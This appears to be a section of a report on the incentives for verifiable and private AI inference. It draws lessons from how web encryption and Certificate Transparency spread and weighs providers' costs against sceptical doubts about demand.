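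Courts put pressure on providers because they can order a company to hand over whatever it can read. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* notes that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. A company that never keeps readable prompts has far less to hand over, which may appeal to both its lawyers and its customers.

Courts also decide who pays for harm, but the incentives for verification are weaker here. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) argues that sellers have no reason to build proof into their systems while the buyer carries the liability. Proof could even hurt an honest provider. If a software mistake sends a customer's requests to the wrong model for an afternoon, missing or failed proofs give the customer's lawyers strong evidence, whereas a provider without proofs can say that it knows of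 no problem. Judges could reverse this incentive by counting missing evidence against the provider, but that would be a large change.

Break-ins get attention quickly, but they can discourage verification as well as encourage it. Dragos's tests made OpenRouter stricter, but a customer who read that OpenRouter had apparently removed Phala could reasonably have concluded that secure hardware was a waste of money. The scandal also doesn't explain OpenAI's new product. Altman announced the test three days after OpenRouter's notice, but OpenAI had already presented the plan at its developer conference on 29 September.

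A legal mandate would create demand most directly, but none of the main AI laws or bills contains one. Export rules may lead to adoption sooner. Nexithon Technologies points out that licences to ship advanced AI chips depend on promises about where the chips go, which authorities check with paperwork and occasional inspections. Lucid sells evidence of a chip's location, and governments could make such evidence a condition of the licence. Data centres would then have some of the technology needed for verification, whether or not customers had asked for it.

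### How encryption spread across the web

From the mid-1990s, browsers could encrypt their connections to websites, but for two decades most website owners didn't set this up. Online shops were an early exception, partly because card companies came to require it. Other owners saw little benefit, since visitors hardly noticed when encryption was missing. It also required a certificate, a digital document that proves a website's identity, which usually cost money and took some skill to install.

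Scandals helped to change this. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over other people's Facebook sessions. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much unencrypted traffic American and British spies were collecting. Several large websites then encrypted all their traffic, but most of the web did not.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google starts to rank encrypted websites slightly higher in its search results |
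| June 2015 | The US government orders its websites to use encryption by the end of 2016 |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opens to the public with free, automatic certificates |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox start to warn about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every unencrypted page "Not secure" |

The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to 58% in June 2017 and 81% by February 2020. The measures overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. They also depended on one another, because warnings would have seemed unfair while certificates cost money, and free certificates alone would have given lazy website owners no reason to adopt encryption.

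Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is an even closer precedent. Many companies could each issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 intruders at one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, issued more than 500 false certificates, and someone used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with logs that allow additions but no deletions, much like the log Apple later built for its AI servers. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

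Few issuers would have used the logs just because they were a good idea. Google planned to make Chrome reject new unlogged certificates starting in October 2017, then postponed the deadline to April 2018. An unlogged certificate issued after that date was nearly worthless, because most people's browsers would refuse it. The logs had already helped expose Symantec, a large issuer that had created certificates for Google's websites without permission. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

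Ordinary users did very little in either case. For years, companies paid extra for certificates that made their names appear beside the web address. Google stopped showing the names there in Chrome in 2019, after research found that people didn't behave differently without them. This finding fits the studies of TEEs and suggests that a badge for verified AI would be a poor way to create demand.

The comparison with web encryption is encouraging for private inference in one respect, because a TEE also adds modest overhead. Google reported in 2010 that encrypting Gmail took less than 1% of its servers' processing work. The relative overhead of a full mathematical proof is thousands of times larger, so a deadline like the ones browser makers set for websites could not make proofs universal today.

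In other respects, adoption is harder for AI. A few browsers carry nearly all web traffic, and Google controlled the most popular one. Businesses reach AI services through their own software, so nobody can change the rules for everyone at once. Let's Encrypt could give certificates away because a computer can check in seconds whether someone controls a web address. Checking that an AI server's software doesn't leak prompts takes skilled people weeks, and they have to check again when the software changes. The server also needs protected graphics chips, which a non-profit can't give away.

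### Why providers hold back

Cost still matters, even for TEEs. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Tina Morrison gives an overhead of 10% for one product that adds signed records to secure hardware. When she gave the talk, she worked for EQTYLab, which sells the product. Besides the computing overhead, a provider has to pay for enough protected machines, engineers who understand them and outside reviewers.

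These costs burden small providers more than large ones. Suppose that reviews and specialist staff cost $2 million a year. A provider with Phala's former traffic, about 20 trillion tokens a year, would have to charge 10 cents more per million tokens to cover them. A provider with a hundred times the traffic would have to add a tenth of a cent. Nexithon Technologies observes that the guarantees are strongest when one company controls the whole path from the customer's request to the chip, which also favours large firms. If a government made verification compulsory, some small hosts would probably close.

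Yet small hosts may gain the most from verification if they can afford it. Customers already trust Google, but a new company has no reputation to offer. Shared software and reviews would lower small hosts' costs, as Let's Encrypt did for small websites. A rule requiring verification would harm them less if it applied only to hosts above a certain size, or only to sensitive data.

Verification also slows product changes. Each new version of the software has a new fingerprint, and customers' devices must be set up to accept it. When attackers are already using a flaw, the provider must either leave it open while outside reviewers check the fix, or ask customers to accept code that nobody outside the company has read.

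OpenAI's engineers expect such trouble. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the company's team for private systems, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties. Staff handling an appeal can't see why a filter blocked an innocent customer unless the customer agrees to show them the conversation.

Providers also worry about trade secrets. Outside reviewers want to read the server software, which may contain years of work on making models run faster. A public series of fingerprints would show competitors how often a company changes its model, even if it revealed nothing about the weights. Cai and colleagues describe how some providers restricted access to output probabilities. This made it harder to check whether those providers were serving customers honestly, and they are likely to guard their other secrets as carefully.

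Private inference also ties providers more closely to Intel, AMD and Nvidia. A company that runs its models on other chips may have to move them to one of these manufacturers' chips before it can offer attestation. If one manufacturer lost control of its signing keys, customers could lose the ability to trust attestations from thousands of services on the same day. Wide adoption would make such a failure more damaging, which might make regulators reluctant to require everyone to use the same hardware.

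Finally, customers may assume a verification badge means more than it does. Chrome used to show a padlock beside the address of every encrypted website, and many people took it to mean that the website was honest. By late 2018, about half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock. In a later Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced it in 2023. Patients might make the same mistake with a "verified AI" label and take it to mean that the AI's medical advice is correct.

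### Is the demand real?

*Decentralized AI*, a sceptical essay, argues that verification appeals more to the people who build it than to potential buyers. On this view, most firms are content to trust OpenAI just as they trust Amazon's cloud service. Very few use verifiable inference in daily work. The essay identifies regulation as the only clear source of top-down demand, although it allows that finance, health care and law may come to need proof.

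Cryptocurrency projects are the obvious exception. The essay credits them with turning zero-knowledge proofs from theory into practice, and they have a use for verified AI. A program on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out, but it can't contact a provider or take one to court. If an AI model's answer decides who gets paid, the program needs evidence it can check by itself. Banks and clinics can rely on contracts, so they don't necessarily have the same need.

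The sellers' backgrounds give the sceptics some support. Phala and NEAR AI both grew out of blockchain projects, and Chainlink and the Arbitrum Foundation, which promote verifiable inference, work in the same industry. StarkWare, which helped Anthropic build FlashProve, became known for its blockchain proofs. These companies have the right skills, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence that hospitals want the product.

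Lucid still has to show that customers will pay regularly for the receipts. The 15-person company closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November. Its investors include the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, and some may care about AI safety as well as profit. Lucid says it has commercial contracts, but according to Nexithon Technologies, its revenue so far comes from engineering work and renting out computers.

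The sceptical case is much weaker for private inference than for proofs of model identity. Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not selling to cryptocurrency traders, and they probably would not build such expensive systems unless they thought privacy had commercial value. In Faisal's report, Altman says that stronger privacy will make leading models useful "for a lot more work". Better evidence will be available once OpenAI announces its price. If businesses can buy the same model with or without private inference, their choices will show how much they value the protection.
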